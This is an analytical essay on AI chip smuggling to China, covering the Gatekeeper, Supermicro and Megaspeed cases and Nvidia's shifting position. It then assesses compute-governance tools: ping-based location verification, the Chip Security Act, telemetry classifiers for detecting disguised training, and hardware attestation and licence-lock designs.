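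Operation Gatekeeper depended on people who had handled the goods. A Houston businessman and his company pleaded guilty to smuggling, and more than $50 million of their funding came from China, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. *Criminal Complaint*, by the Commerce Department agent O'Neill (2025), describes an interview with a representative of an American logistics company on 10 May 2025. Agents learned that 14 pallets were in a New Jersey warehouse and 26 more were on their way. The representative also gave them photographs, delivery orders and details of the workers relabelling the chips. Two days later an undercover agent watched the relabelling, and the authorities then impounded the chips.

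The people expecting the chips thought the undercover agent had stolen them. According to *Criminal Complaint*, written by a second agent (Fox, 2025), one of them offered a million dollars to get the chips back but wanted them inspected first, and the inspectors led investigators to a company in Virginia. An employee there agreed to cooperate, but not in exchange for money or leniency.

These were human sources, but the employee and one of the relabelling workers talked only after agents had found them. The logistics representative spoke to agents who were already investigating, and the Justice Department's announcement does not explain what started the investigation. The relabelling worker had done four or five such jobs. He knew from videos that exporting these products to China was forbidden, and he suspected that the work "was not a good thing". But he had entered the United States illegally,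 according to O'Neill, which gave him a strong reason to avoid officials. Rewards and protection for people who report are meant to outweigh such reasons. He received his instructions through a group chat with 20 to 30 members, and the wider conspiracy had been running for 18 months by the time of the interview, so many people could have reported it.

The Supermicro case is much larger. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a co-founder of the company, a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker directed a Southeast Asian company to buy servers and pass them on to China. At least $510 million worth of servers went to China over a few weeks in April and May 2025. According to Nonpro Archive's summary of the indictment, *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted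 AI servers to China* (2026), Supermicro's compliance staff noticed the growing orders, held shipments and began audits, but the defendants had the holds removed and arranged for a friendly auditor.

When the manufacturer audited the buyer's warehouse in August 2025, the conspirators showed it thousands of non-working replicas. They prepared some of the same replicas for a Commerce Department inspection in December. Surveillance cameras filmed the preparations, but the Justice Department does not explain how investigators obtained the footage or what first alerted them. The broker pleaded guilty in October 2026 (China Economic Review, *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China*, 2026). The co-founder denies the charges (Constantin, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, 2026).

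The replicas show that inspectors can be fooled if they only count boxes and read labels. The proposed Chip Security Act would require a remote check that the chip itself must respond to, which a replica could not do. Satellite images might also have helped. The defendants used false leases to suggest that the buyer had enough data centre space. Epoch AI puts the whole purchase at about 80,000 chips, which would need between 110 and 170 megawatts to run, and a site that large would have been hard to miss in a satellite image of the address.

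The ALX case appears to rest mainly on paperwork. According to the Justice Department, two people founded a California company shortly after the licence requirement took effect and exported chips through it for almost three years. Investigators reviewed export records, business records and company websites, according to a parallel Justice Department announcement. Much of this evidence must have existed soon after each shipment left, but it was no use until someone examined it. Investigators also catch small schemes. In November 2025 prosecutors charged four people with sending hundreds of chips through Malaysia, using a fake property business in Florida as cover, according to Bloomberg's *US Accuses Four of Smuggling Advanced Nvidia Chips to China* (2025).

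Reuters reported in August 2025 that American authorities had hidden location trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought likely to be diverted. The Justice Department's announcements of Gatekeeper and the Supermicro case mention no trackers, so it is unclear whether trackers contributed to either. Because investigators must suspect a shipment before they put a tracker in it, trackers are better suited to following up a tip than to finding an unknown smuggler. A tracker in the packaging is also lost when the goods are moved to new boxes, as they were in both cases.

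### What journalists found

Reporters found the trade well before prosecutors brought any of these four cases. According to Allen's *Written Testimony* to a committee of the House of Representatives, The Information interviewed participants in eight smuggling networks in mid-2024, and each network provided evidence of deals worth more than 100 million dollars. In July 2024 the Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 dealers and contacted 25 of them. The dealers needed customers, and selling restricted chips is legal in China, so they had little reason to hide. Epoch AI estimates that about 82 per cent of smuggled chips pass through such middlemen. A government that bought chips for a secret project would not have to advertise, and reporters would find its purchases much harder to detect.

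Bloomberg found the largest discrepancy at Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips since 2023, but Nvidia had found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. A treaty inspector would make the same kind of comparison, but a mismatch is only a reason to investigate. The other 50,000 chips may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at a site that Nvidia had not visited. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none were smuggled, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

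The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up nine tenths of the H100-equivalents on Epoch AI's list. If both had stayed hidden, the known total would have been about 30,000 instead of 282,000.

### Nvidia's change of position

Nvidia knows more than any reporter about where its chips go, but it was slow to acknowledge the smuggling. In May 2025 it said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". It also dismissed smuggling allegations as "tall tales", according to the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD, 2026). On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". He had never publicly acknowledged this before, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026).

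The denial looks worse in light of what else Huang told the senators, which shows that Nvidia had at least some reason for suspicion when it told the public there was no evidence. Huang had learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. At some later point, Nvidia learned that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips in its data centres. In June 2025, the month after the denial, Nvidia put Megaspeed on a list of companies it would not sell to. An investigation is not proof, and in his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) he maintains that he did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips.

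Nvidia earns the same from a chip whether the buyer keeps it in Malaysia or sends it on to China. This is a good reason not to rely on a manufacturer's assurances, though its records are essential. The senators also questioned Huang about his relationship with a Megaspeed executive.

Jensen Huang's testimony did little to establish the scale of the smuggling. Senators pressed him on how many chips had gone to Megaspeed, and he gave evasive answers, according to *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026). McGuire adds that Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after June 2025. Nvidia's refusal to sell to Megaspeed therefore did not stop it from getting the chips, and may have left Nvidia knowing less about where they went.

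### What the caught cases can show

These four cases are good evidence that tips, interviews, audits and trade records can expose smuggling. They cannot show how often smuggling goes undetected, because they include only schemes that were discovered.

Two independent lists of smuggling schemes could be used to estimate the total number of schemes, including those nobody has found. Suppose reporters had found 20 schemes and prosecutors 10, with 5 on both lists. Prosecutors would then have caught a quarter of the schemes known to reporters. This suggests that they caught about a quarter of all schemes, so there would be about 40 in total. Real lists are hard to compare because smugglers talk to reporters under assumed names. Epoch AI cannot tell, for example, how much of the $1 billion in smuggled chips that the Financial Times reported in 2025 was also part of the Supermicro case. Investigators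 also read the news, so the two lists would not be fully independent. The overlap would then be too large and the estimated total too small.

The known cases are also skewed towards smuggling that passes through the United States, where prosecutors can seize goods and arrest people. All four involved American sellers or exporters. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told Tavenner that most AI chips are made abroad and may never enter the country, which makes their diversion harder for American investigators to detect.

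Court documents also give an incomplete picture of how smuggling is detected, because prosecutors have to prove a crime but may prefer not to reveal how they learned of it. Feldgoise lists intelligence among the Commerce Department's sources, along with trade and licensing data, tips from industry, voluntary disclosures and inspections abroad. Some of the investigations whose origins are unknown may have started with an informant or an intercepted message.

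The dates give a rough idea of how long detection took, although the time from the start of a scheme to the charges overstates the delay. In Gatekeeper, agents impounded chips about seven months after the Houston exports began, and the first guilty plea came five months later. Even so, detection often came too late to stop the chips from being used. In the Supermicro case, the servers that left for China in April and May 2025 had the performance of about 29,000 H100s, by Epoch AI's conversion. If their new owner had installed them at once, they could have completed a training run of 10^26 operations in about 100 days. The run would have ended in late August 2025, the same month that Supermicro's auditors were looking at replicas.

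## Locating exported chips by the time they take to reply

The replicas in the Supermicro case would have failed a remote check that only real chips can pass. The leading proposal for such a check is delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification. It works because no signal travels faster than light, so a chip that replies quickly must be close by.

### From milliseconds to kilometres

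A landmark, which is a trusted server at a known location, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends the signature back. The server checks the signature and uses the time the exchange took to calculate the chip's maximum possible distance.

Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km in a millisecond, roughly two thirds of its speed in empty space. The signal has to go out and come back, so:

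maximum distance in km = 200 × reply time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A reply within 5 milliseconds therefore means the chip is within 500 km of the server. A circle of that radius around a server in Singapore includes Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra but no part of China. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km away, so a chip there would need at least about 26 milliseconds to reply. It would actually take longer, because cables do not run straight and the equipment along the way adds delays.

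Every millisecond of delay not spent on travel, such as the time the chip takes to sign, adds 100 km to the radius. This hardly matters in Singapore, but it matters a lot near a border. Hanoi is about 140 km from China, so a reply to a server there would rule out China only if it came within 1.4 milliseconds.

A fast reply proves that a chip is nearby, because the reply cannot arrive before the signal has had time to travel. A slow reply does not prove that the chip is far away, because the owner can hold the reply back or send it through a longer cable. A chip that takes 40 milliseconds to reply to Singapore may be in Shenzhen, or in Singapore on a congested line. This suits export controls quite well, because an honest owner in Singapore needs only a decent connection to prove that the chip is nearby, while a smuggler cannot produce that proof.

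The calculation is safe only if it assumes a high enough signal speed. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, warns that a cheat could use a private fibre line, which avoids the congestion and detours of the public internet. A verifier who assumed 100 km per millisecond, based on ordinary traffic, would take a 5-millisecond reply to mean the chip was within 250 km, when a chip on a private line could be 500 km away. Assuming the full speed of fibre prevents this error. A very cautious verifier would assume the speed of light in air, about 300 km per millisecond, because microwave links come close to it. A 5-millisecond reply would then place the chip within 750 km, and the fastest possible reply from Shenzhen would fall to about 17 milliseconds, still well above 5.

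### The key, and why GPS will not do

The reply time shows where the signature was produced. That is the chip's location only if nothing else can produce the signature. An owner who copied the key onto an ordinary computer in Singapore could make that computer reply promptly for a chip in Shenzhen. Without the key, the computer would have to forward each challenge to Shenzhen and wait the 26 milliseconds for a reply. The owner also cannot prepare signatures in advance, because the number is different every time.

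Each chip has its own key, so hiding 10,000 chips means extracting 10,000 keys. That would deter most smugglers, though perhaps not a state with its own chip laboratories. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each chip by its physical peculiarities instead of a stored key, and they re-identified up to 100 per cent of chips in small tests. This is promising, but a verifier would have to tell apart millions of chips, some held by people trying to make them pass for other chips.

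GPS seems the obvious alternative, and it is far more precise. The trouble is that a GPS receiver calculates its own position from the signals it picks up and then reports the result, so whoever controls those signals controls the answer. With reply times, the verifier makes the measurement. GPS signals also fail to reach chips inside data centres, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains. IAPS compared three approaches:

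| Method | Typical accuracy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| GPS | 3 to 100 metres | Equipment costing about 200 dollars can fake the signals |
| Nearby phone masts and wifi | 50 to 500 metres | Relies on insecure public networks and usually needs an added antenna |
| Reply time | 10 to 1,000 km | Needs many secure servers, and a capable attacker can still manipulate it |

Reply times are much the least accurate of the three, but an export rule mostly concerns which country a chip is in.

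### What CSET found

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is the fullest assessment so far. Feldgoise and two colleagues assessed whether methods were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and only reply times and physical inspections met all four criteria. Checks must be repeatable because an owner could otherwise pass one in Malaysia and ship the chip to China the following week. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the other methods, including video inspections and asking owners to mail their chips to an inspector, all fell short on security.

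The researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips the two remaining methods, inspections and reply times, would find for the money. Inspections did not beat reply times in any scenario. However, the scenarios are combinations of the researchers' own assumptions, and nobody has yet tried such a system on real smugglers at scale. The advantage of reply times is still easy to believe, because an inspector has to travel to every site, whereas a server can challenge another thousand chips at little extra cost. CSET still recommends a small number of inspections alongside the remote checks.

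CSET expects location checks to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but it also finds serious shortcomings that it thinks others have neglected. One is accuracy, which is about 20 miles (32 km) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). Accuracy at that level requires a reply within a third of a millisecond, which is possible only with a nearby server and an excellent connection. Feldgoise thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the checks would deter.

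IAPS had earlier estimated that a software-only system would cost under a million dollars to set up and run for several years. That much money would buy about 32 chips at the average price in the Supermicro case. CSET's more ambitious design involves between 39 and 500 landmark servers, according to *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, a critical analysis from the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. More servers mean shorter distances to the chips and a smaller area where each chip could be, but someone has to secure and maintain all of them.

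The designers also have to decide which part of the chip's system should sign the reply. Ordinary software is the cheapest and least secure option. Dedicated hardware is the most secure but cannot help with chips already in use. CSET recommends firmware, the low-level code that a manufacturer supplies with a chip and can later update. The R Street Institute suspects that CSET chose firmware only because it was the least bad option. That may be true, but it is a weak objection to using firmware.

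A measured location is useful only if the verifier knows where the chip is supposed to be. An AI chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and each of them may lose track of it. CSET therefore wants one body to keep the record for every chip, even as it changes hands, and an independent operator to run the servers. Even chips in China would need such a record. The United States has decided to sell H200s there (Tang and Tran, 2026, *A Changing Export Control Landscape*), and if a licensed H200 and a smuggled one are in the same city, a verifier can tell them apart only by their paperwork.

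### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that estimates where its chips are. The company announced it in December 2025 as a tool for customers to monitor their own chips, and would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026). A small program on the customer's servers collects telemetry about the chips' health, integrity and inventory, which Nvidia combines with reply times and other measurements to estimate their location. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). That is about half a per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips.

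On 30 November 2026, three days before Jensen Huang testified to the Senate about smuggling, Nvidia announced that it would make the tool compulsory for "neoclouds", newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, outside the United States. Nvidia said the aim was to help combat "possible smuggling and diversion" (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). It also created the post of compliance chief, who will report to Huang and the board (Stanciuc, 2026, *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*). Nvidia gave no start date for the requirement, according to Voltgrid News.

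The new rule would presumably have applied to Megaspeed, the cloud company in Singapore. It would do less about shell companies that never claim to run a cloud. Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, a conflict of interest that CSET's independent operator would avoid. Still, the tool weakens the argument that location checks are impractical. So does a demonstration of delay-based checks on H100s, which *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* (Dorsey, 2026) mentions.

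### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, his version would have required advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export, possibly including regular check-ins with a server, and would have required exporters to report credible evidence of diversion.

A House committee passed a revised text of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes its main provisions. Within a year of the Act becoming law, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips that go abroad. The mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification of whether the product has been illegally diverted", but only as far as practicable and with techniques feasible on the day the Act becomes law.

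The definition of a mechanism is broad enough to include software, firmware, hardware, physical measures and "periodic on-site audits or inventories". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that reply times are the toughest option in the draft, which would also accept inspections or companies' statements about their own chips. The Commerce Department would choose among these options, so even if the Act passes, chips might never have to reply to a landmark server.

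Rehman, who writes as a layperson, objects that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, so an owner could prepare for them. The conspirators in the Supermicro case did this with replicas before a Commerce Department visit. If the department settles for audits, it should at least insist on short notice.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, recalls that the reaction of Nvidia's representatives in private was "yeah, of course we can do this". They never put it in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when asked to confirm it.

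Supporters have tried to pass the measure as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always approves. On 3 December 2026, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee backed adding a group of chip bills to it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Five days later, a senior House Republican released the bill's text. It contains new requirements for businesses to track their chips (Shepardson and Freifeld, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, 2026). These are presumably a version of the Chip Security Act, but the House had not yet voted on the bill.

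### Older chips

Chips that Nvidia has already sold have no location feature, and nobody can add hardware to them. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* argues that a firmware update would be enough to add the feature. This is probably right for recent models, but the R Street Institute notes that some export-controlled chips lack the secure area that would hold the key and sign the reply.

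Someone also has to install the update. A company in Malaysia that wants to keep buying from Nvidia has a good reason to install it, but the owner of a smuggled chip does not. So the update would help find chips that leave Malaysia next year, but not the hundreds of thousands that have already reached China. Those will matter less as newer chips outperform them, though they could still do a lot of training in the meantime.

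### Chips rented to a barred user

Tracking a chip's location can help detect smuggling, which requires moving the chip, but not remote use by customers elsewhere. Tech Policy Press's *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, whose location would be the same whether it was serving an American company or an intermediary with ties to China. Tang and Tran regard remote access through the cloud as the easiest way for barred users to get compute.

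I find no good technical reply to this among supporters of tracking.

Reply times can help locate a chip, but proving what it computes takes other tools. A company that rented 100,000 H100s in Malaysia could finish a training run of 10^26 operations in a month while every chip replied on time. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats where a chip is, who uses it and what they use it for as separate things to verify.

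Rules on cloud companies can cover part of the gap. The Commerce Department has issued new rules on remote access that affect Malaysia and Singapore in particular, and Nvidia plans to apply them to servers worldwide, according to Martin. The defence bill would also make the department require licences for remote access to AI chips, Shepardson and Freifeld report. These rules work only if the cloud company knows who its customer really is, and a shell company can rent chips as easily as it can buy them. But renting leaves the chips with a company that has contracts, payment records and staff, which an investigator can reach more easily than a warehouse in Shenzhen.

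### Privacy and the fear of hidden access

A simple location check reveals little. The server receives a signature and a reply time, which place the chip somewhere in a circle tens or hundreds of kilometres wide. According to Transformer, the chip's exact location and the data on it remain private. The central record of chips and their owners is more sensitive, since competitors would want to see it. Nvidia's own tool, Fleet Intelligence, also collects more than a location check needs, which gives customers who worry about privacy more reason to object to it.

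Foreign buyers' deeper worry is that a feature built to satisfy Washington could also let Washington spy on their chips or switch them off. Nvidia has made the same point with the slogan "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, says the Act forbids such things. But the clause it quotes only bars reading the Act as requiring a mechanism that hinders the chip, such as a kill switch. It does not stop a manufacturer from adding one or a later law from requiring one.

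The buyers' suspicion is plausible. IAPS discusses "region locking", in which a chip stops working if nobody can verify its location. A buyer who has read about the trackers hidden in some shipments, for example in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025), may not fully trust assurances about firmware.

The R Street Institute also warns that a new communication path into a chip's secure area, which keeps keys and data away from everything else, could give attackers a way in. This may overstate the change, because chips with secure areas can already sign statements about themselves when ordinary software passes on a request. Still, any new code there carries some risk, and independent experts should be able to examine it. The institute's argument about the landmark servers is stronger. Attackers could overload them, or slow the traffic to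 a rival's data centre so that its chips seemed to have moved.

Beijing denounced the plan to put three chip measures into the defence bill as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). One of the three concerns chipmaking equipment, so Beijing was not objecting to location checks in particular. A more direct sign of Chinese suspicion came in July 2025, when China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in its H20 chip.

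It is doubtful that American policy should yield much to this concern. Tang and Tran find that even permission to buy H200s does not seem to have changed China's push to make its own chips. Buyers in Southeast Asia and the Gulf matter more, because they have a real choice of supplier. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that without location checks the United States would have to restrict exports to such countries more broadly, which would drive them towards Chinese chips. If so, a Malaysian company might well prefer an American chip whose location can be checked to no American chip at all.

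### When a chip does not reply

The simplest way to defeat the check is to disconnect the chip. A data centre can train a model without any link to the outside world, so a hidden one can keep training without replying. Region locking would prevent this by disabling chips that don't check in, but an overloaded landmark server would then shut down innocent data centres too. It would also confirm the buyers' worst fears.

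When the verifier receives no valid reply, the chip may be in China, but it may also be broken, switched off, still in its crate or behind a strict firewall. Some legitimate sites never connect to the internet, and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund suggests auditing them. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes another approach, in which neighbouring systems confirm one another's locations.

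Suppose the United States tracked a million exported chips and smugglers had taken 10,000 of them, none of which replied. If 2 per cent of the remaining chips were also silent in a given week, that would add another 19,800, and only about a third of the silent chips would be smuggled. It would be unfair to punish an owner on those odds, but they would greatly help an investigator, who would otherwise be looking for one smuggled chip in a hundred.

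Investigators can narrow the search further by looking at which chips fail to reply and for how long. Breakdowns are spread across many owners and power cuts are temporary, so neither is a good explanation when two thousand chips delivered to one buyer have never replied. The investigator can ask the buyer to connect them, which an honest owner can usually do within days but a buyer who has only replicas cannot.

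At Megaspeed, such a check could have produced a list of serial numbers for the 50,000 chips that were unaccounted for, with the date each chip last replied, if it ever did. The list would not have shown where the chips were, so someone would still have had to follow the shipping papers, visit the warehouses and talk to the people who moved the crates.

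## Telling from the hardware whether chips are training a model

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but enforcing a limit on AI training requires knowing what the chip is computing. The easiest evidence to collect is telemetry, the routine measurements that a running chip takes of itself. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested how well these measurements reveal training, including when someone tries to disguise it, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*.

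To run a finished model, a chip only has to work through it from input to output, which is called a forward pass. To train the model, the chip must also work backwards to find out how each internal number should change, which takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. Training on a given amount of text therefore takes about three times as much energy as processing it with a finished model. An operator can spread the extra work over time but cannot train the model without it.

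### The telemetry study

Once a second, the researchers recorded nine measurements: how busy the processor and the memory were, how much memory was in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data flowing into and out of the chip. Nvidia's standard software provides all nine without noticeably slowing the chip, and none of them contains the model, its data or its code. An alternative method, WAVE, reads more detailed counters but makes a workload take 13 to 54 times as long.

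| Workload | Runs |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 446 |
| Disguised training | 421 |
| Running finished models | 352 |
| Other work, such as scientific computing and cryptocurrency mining, and idle chips | 185 |

The 1,404 runs covered nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200, in machines with up to eight chips. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that sorts readings into categories, to label each 30-second stretch as training or something else. It labelled 98.2 per cent of the stretches correctly. It missed 1.1 per cent of the training stretches and wrongly flagged 3.1 per cent of the others as training.

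These figures include the disguised runs, but the classifier had learned from other runs with the same disguises. On undisguised runs, it was over 99 per cent accurate, even on a model of Nvidia chip that was not in its training data.

In each of five rounds, the researchers invented new disguises, retrained the classifier on them, and then tried to fool the improved version. Once the classifier had seen examples of a disguise, it caught that disguise every time. Disguises nobody has seen before pose a greater risk to a verifier, so the researchers also left each of the 20 families of disguises out of the training in turn and tested the classifier on the missing family. Accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent when the inventor of the disguise knew nothing about the classifier's inner workings, but detection fell to between 43 and 87 per cent when the inventor had studied them.

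A verifier should therefore keep the latest classifier secret. This is easiest if the classifier runs on the verifier's own computers, but then the readings have to leave the data centre, and some operators will object.

Disguises worked least well on machines with several chips, where the classifier caught at least 99.6 per cent of them, partly because chips that train a model together have to exchange a lot of data. This is the most encouraging result, since nobody trains a leading model on one chip. But the tests used at most eight chips, while a leading model may need 100,000. All the experiments together took about 117 chip-hours, which a cluster of 1,000 chips uses in seven minutes. The same researchers invented both the disguises and the defences, whereas a state could assign a large team to the disguises alone.

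### Ten true alarms and twenty false ones

Suppose a verifier monitors 1,000 clusters, 10 of which break the rule, with a test that correctly identifies 98 per cent of violating clusters and 98 per cent of compliant ones. On average, the test flags 9.8 of the 10 violating clusters and 19.8 of the 990 compliant ones. Even with a test this accurate, about two-thirds of the alarms are false.

The telemetry study's error rates would give about 30 false alarms, but they apply to 30-second stretches, and a verifier has to judge a whole cluster over weeks. A day has 2,880 such stretches, so a chip that isn't training a model would set off about 88 false alarms a day if each stretch counted separately. Measuring what share of a chip's day resembles training would remove nearly all of these if the errors were random. They probably aren't, because a program that resembles training will go on resembling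 it all day. The study gives no error rate for whole clusters, so it doesn't show how many innocent operators would be suspected.

A second test would help if it failed for different reasons than the first. If it was also right 98 per cent of the time, applying it to the 30 flagged clusters would keep nearly all the violators and leave fewer than one innocent cluster flagged on average. A meter on the site's power supply would be a poor choice, because a program that draws power like a training run could fool both tests.

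Traffic between servers is a better sign of training. When many copies of a model train together, they must keep exchanging their adjustments, whereas copies that answer customers exchange little data. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, measured the difference on two servers with two chips each. Training sent about a gigabyte a second between the servers, 100,000 times the roughly 10 kilobytes a second sent when running a finished model.

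One proposal is to limit traffic to about 1 megabyte a second, which would make large-scale training impractically slow and easy to notice. The limit remained effective against a training method that cut traffic about a hundredfold, but better methods of this kind are the main threat to the idea. The limit would also need exceptions, since loading a model onto the servers briefly exceeds it and image generation came fairly close, at 700 kilobytes a second.

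### Who controls the readings

All these results assume that the readings are genuine. That is reasonable when a cloud company checks on a customer, because the company controls the machine and the customer only runs programs on it. Such a classifier could therefore help detect training on chips that foreign companies rent in Malaysia or Singapore. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already collects telemetry, though mainly for other purposes.

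An operator who owns the machine can send the verifier false numbers. Rahman and Tajdari list three protections that the chip would need. The monitoring program must read the counters by a route the operator cannot alter. The chip must sign the readings together with a fresh random number, so that the operator cannot resend old readings that showed no training. The operator must also be unable to replace the monitoring program with a less strict version.

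A verifier could also use sensors outside the chip. The telemetry researchers used an ordinary smart plug to check the power readings of one desktop machine, and *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) uses separate sensors to measure the current flowing into an H200. The verifier would have to protect the sensors and their wiring, but that may be easier than protecting the inside of somebody else's chip.

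### Stronger designs

In July 2026, leading figures from all the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on technology for pacing AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo is an engineering firm that builds some of that technology. The main designs differ in what they prove, who receives the proof and how developed they are.

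| Design | What it proves or enforces | Who can rely on it | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure boot | The chip started with approved software | The chip's owner, and outsiders if the chip signs a report | In use |
| Workload attestation | Which code and model the chip loaded | A customer or regulator who trusts the chip's maker | Exists in some chips, but not secure enough for a treaty |
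| Signed activity records | A list of declared jobs matches the measurements | A regulator or treaty body | Prototype with 16 chips |
| Licence lock | The chip stops when its permission runs out | Whoever issues the licences | Design |
| Network taps with recomputation | The declared jobs produced the recorded traffic | A verifier who trusts the taps | Pilot on one rack |
| FlexHEG | The chip follows whatever rules its guard processor contains | The owner, a regulator or other chips | Design |
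| Traffic fingerprinting | The declared jobs account for what entered and left the cluster | A verifier who never sees the data | Design |

### Signed statements and licences

With secure boot, a chip checks the signature on its basic software each time it starts and runs the software only if the chip's maker has approved it. Computer makers introduced secure boot to keep out malware. Verification depends on it because an operator who could change that software could also change what the chip reports.

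With attestation, the chip runs a job in a sealed area that even the chip's owner cannot inspect, and signs a statement about the code it loaded. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that a developer could use this to prove claims about a workload without revealing the model or the training data. The H100 already has such an area, but the paper concludes that attestation on AI chips needs more research before governments can depend on it.

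Few AI services offer attestation to their customers. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), Google rents out sealed virtual machines, but customers who use its Gemini models through the cloud get no attestation, nor do customers of Amazon's equivalent service. Anthropic and OpenAI do not document any attestation for customers. *Beyond Training* estimates that companies could provide it within two or three years if a regulator required it, since most of the technology exists.

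Attestation shows that a particular job ran, but the chip may have done something else afterwards, so the verifier has to account for all of the chip's time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calls this compute accounting. The operator declares its jobs, the verifier confirms as many as possible, and the unconfirmed time must be too short for a violation.

That is demanding at a large site. A cluster of 100,000 H100s provides 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier confirmed 95 per cent of them, the remaining 3.6 million would still be enough for about 5 × 10^24 operations. This is a twentieth of a 10^26 cap but five times the lowest cap in the proposed treaties.

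Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes the startup's attempt to keep such accounts automatically. Lucid is fitting monitoring equipment to two servers with eight H100s each at a government-funded research institute. The operator signs a list of jobs, and a separate computer compares the list with the chips' power use, network activity and attestations. The computer then issues a receipt containing a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can delete or alter an old receipt unnoticed.

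The institute's experts will attack the system without showing Lucid their plans first, and the results will be published even if the attacks succeed. This is a better test than most designs in the field have had. Lucid says the system is not ready for a treaty, and that nobody has worked out how to scale it from two servers to 100,000 chips.

A licence lock instead limits how much a chip can be used, and reveals nothing about the workload. Rahman and Tajdari note that the researcher James Petrie has proposed a version for export controls that needs only a change to the chip's firmware. The licence is a signed file that permits one chip to do a set amount of work. When that runs out, the chip stops until it gets another licence. The operator can bring the file in on a disk, so the lock works even in a data centre with no internet connection, where a location check gets no reply.

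The licensing authority can refuse to renew licences until inspectors have visited or the operator has handed over its records. The licences would have to be short, because 100,000 H100s could finish a forbidden run of 10^26 operations before a monthly licence expired.

This is the kill switch that foreign buyers fear. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action, which here could mean that no single government could withhold a licence. That might satisfy a treaty partner, but it would appeal less to the US government, which can currently set its export rules alone.

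### Guard processors and network taps

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes a version of the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) in which a tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a second processor that acts as a guard. All data and instructions pass through the guard, which can encrypt them, sign records of them, or block any that break its rules. It could, for example, save snapshots of the chip's memory for a later check, or stop the chip from joining a larger cluster.

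The flexibility is the main attraction, since governments could change the rules without replacing the chips. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider building the guard into new hardware, adding it to existing hardware, or changing only firmware or software. In November 2024, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that engineers could design and test one retrofitted version in under two years. Two years have now passed, and the 2026 pilots are still testing parts of such systems.

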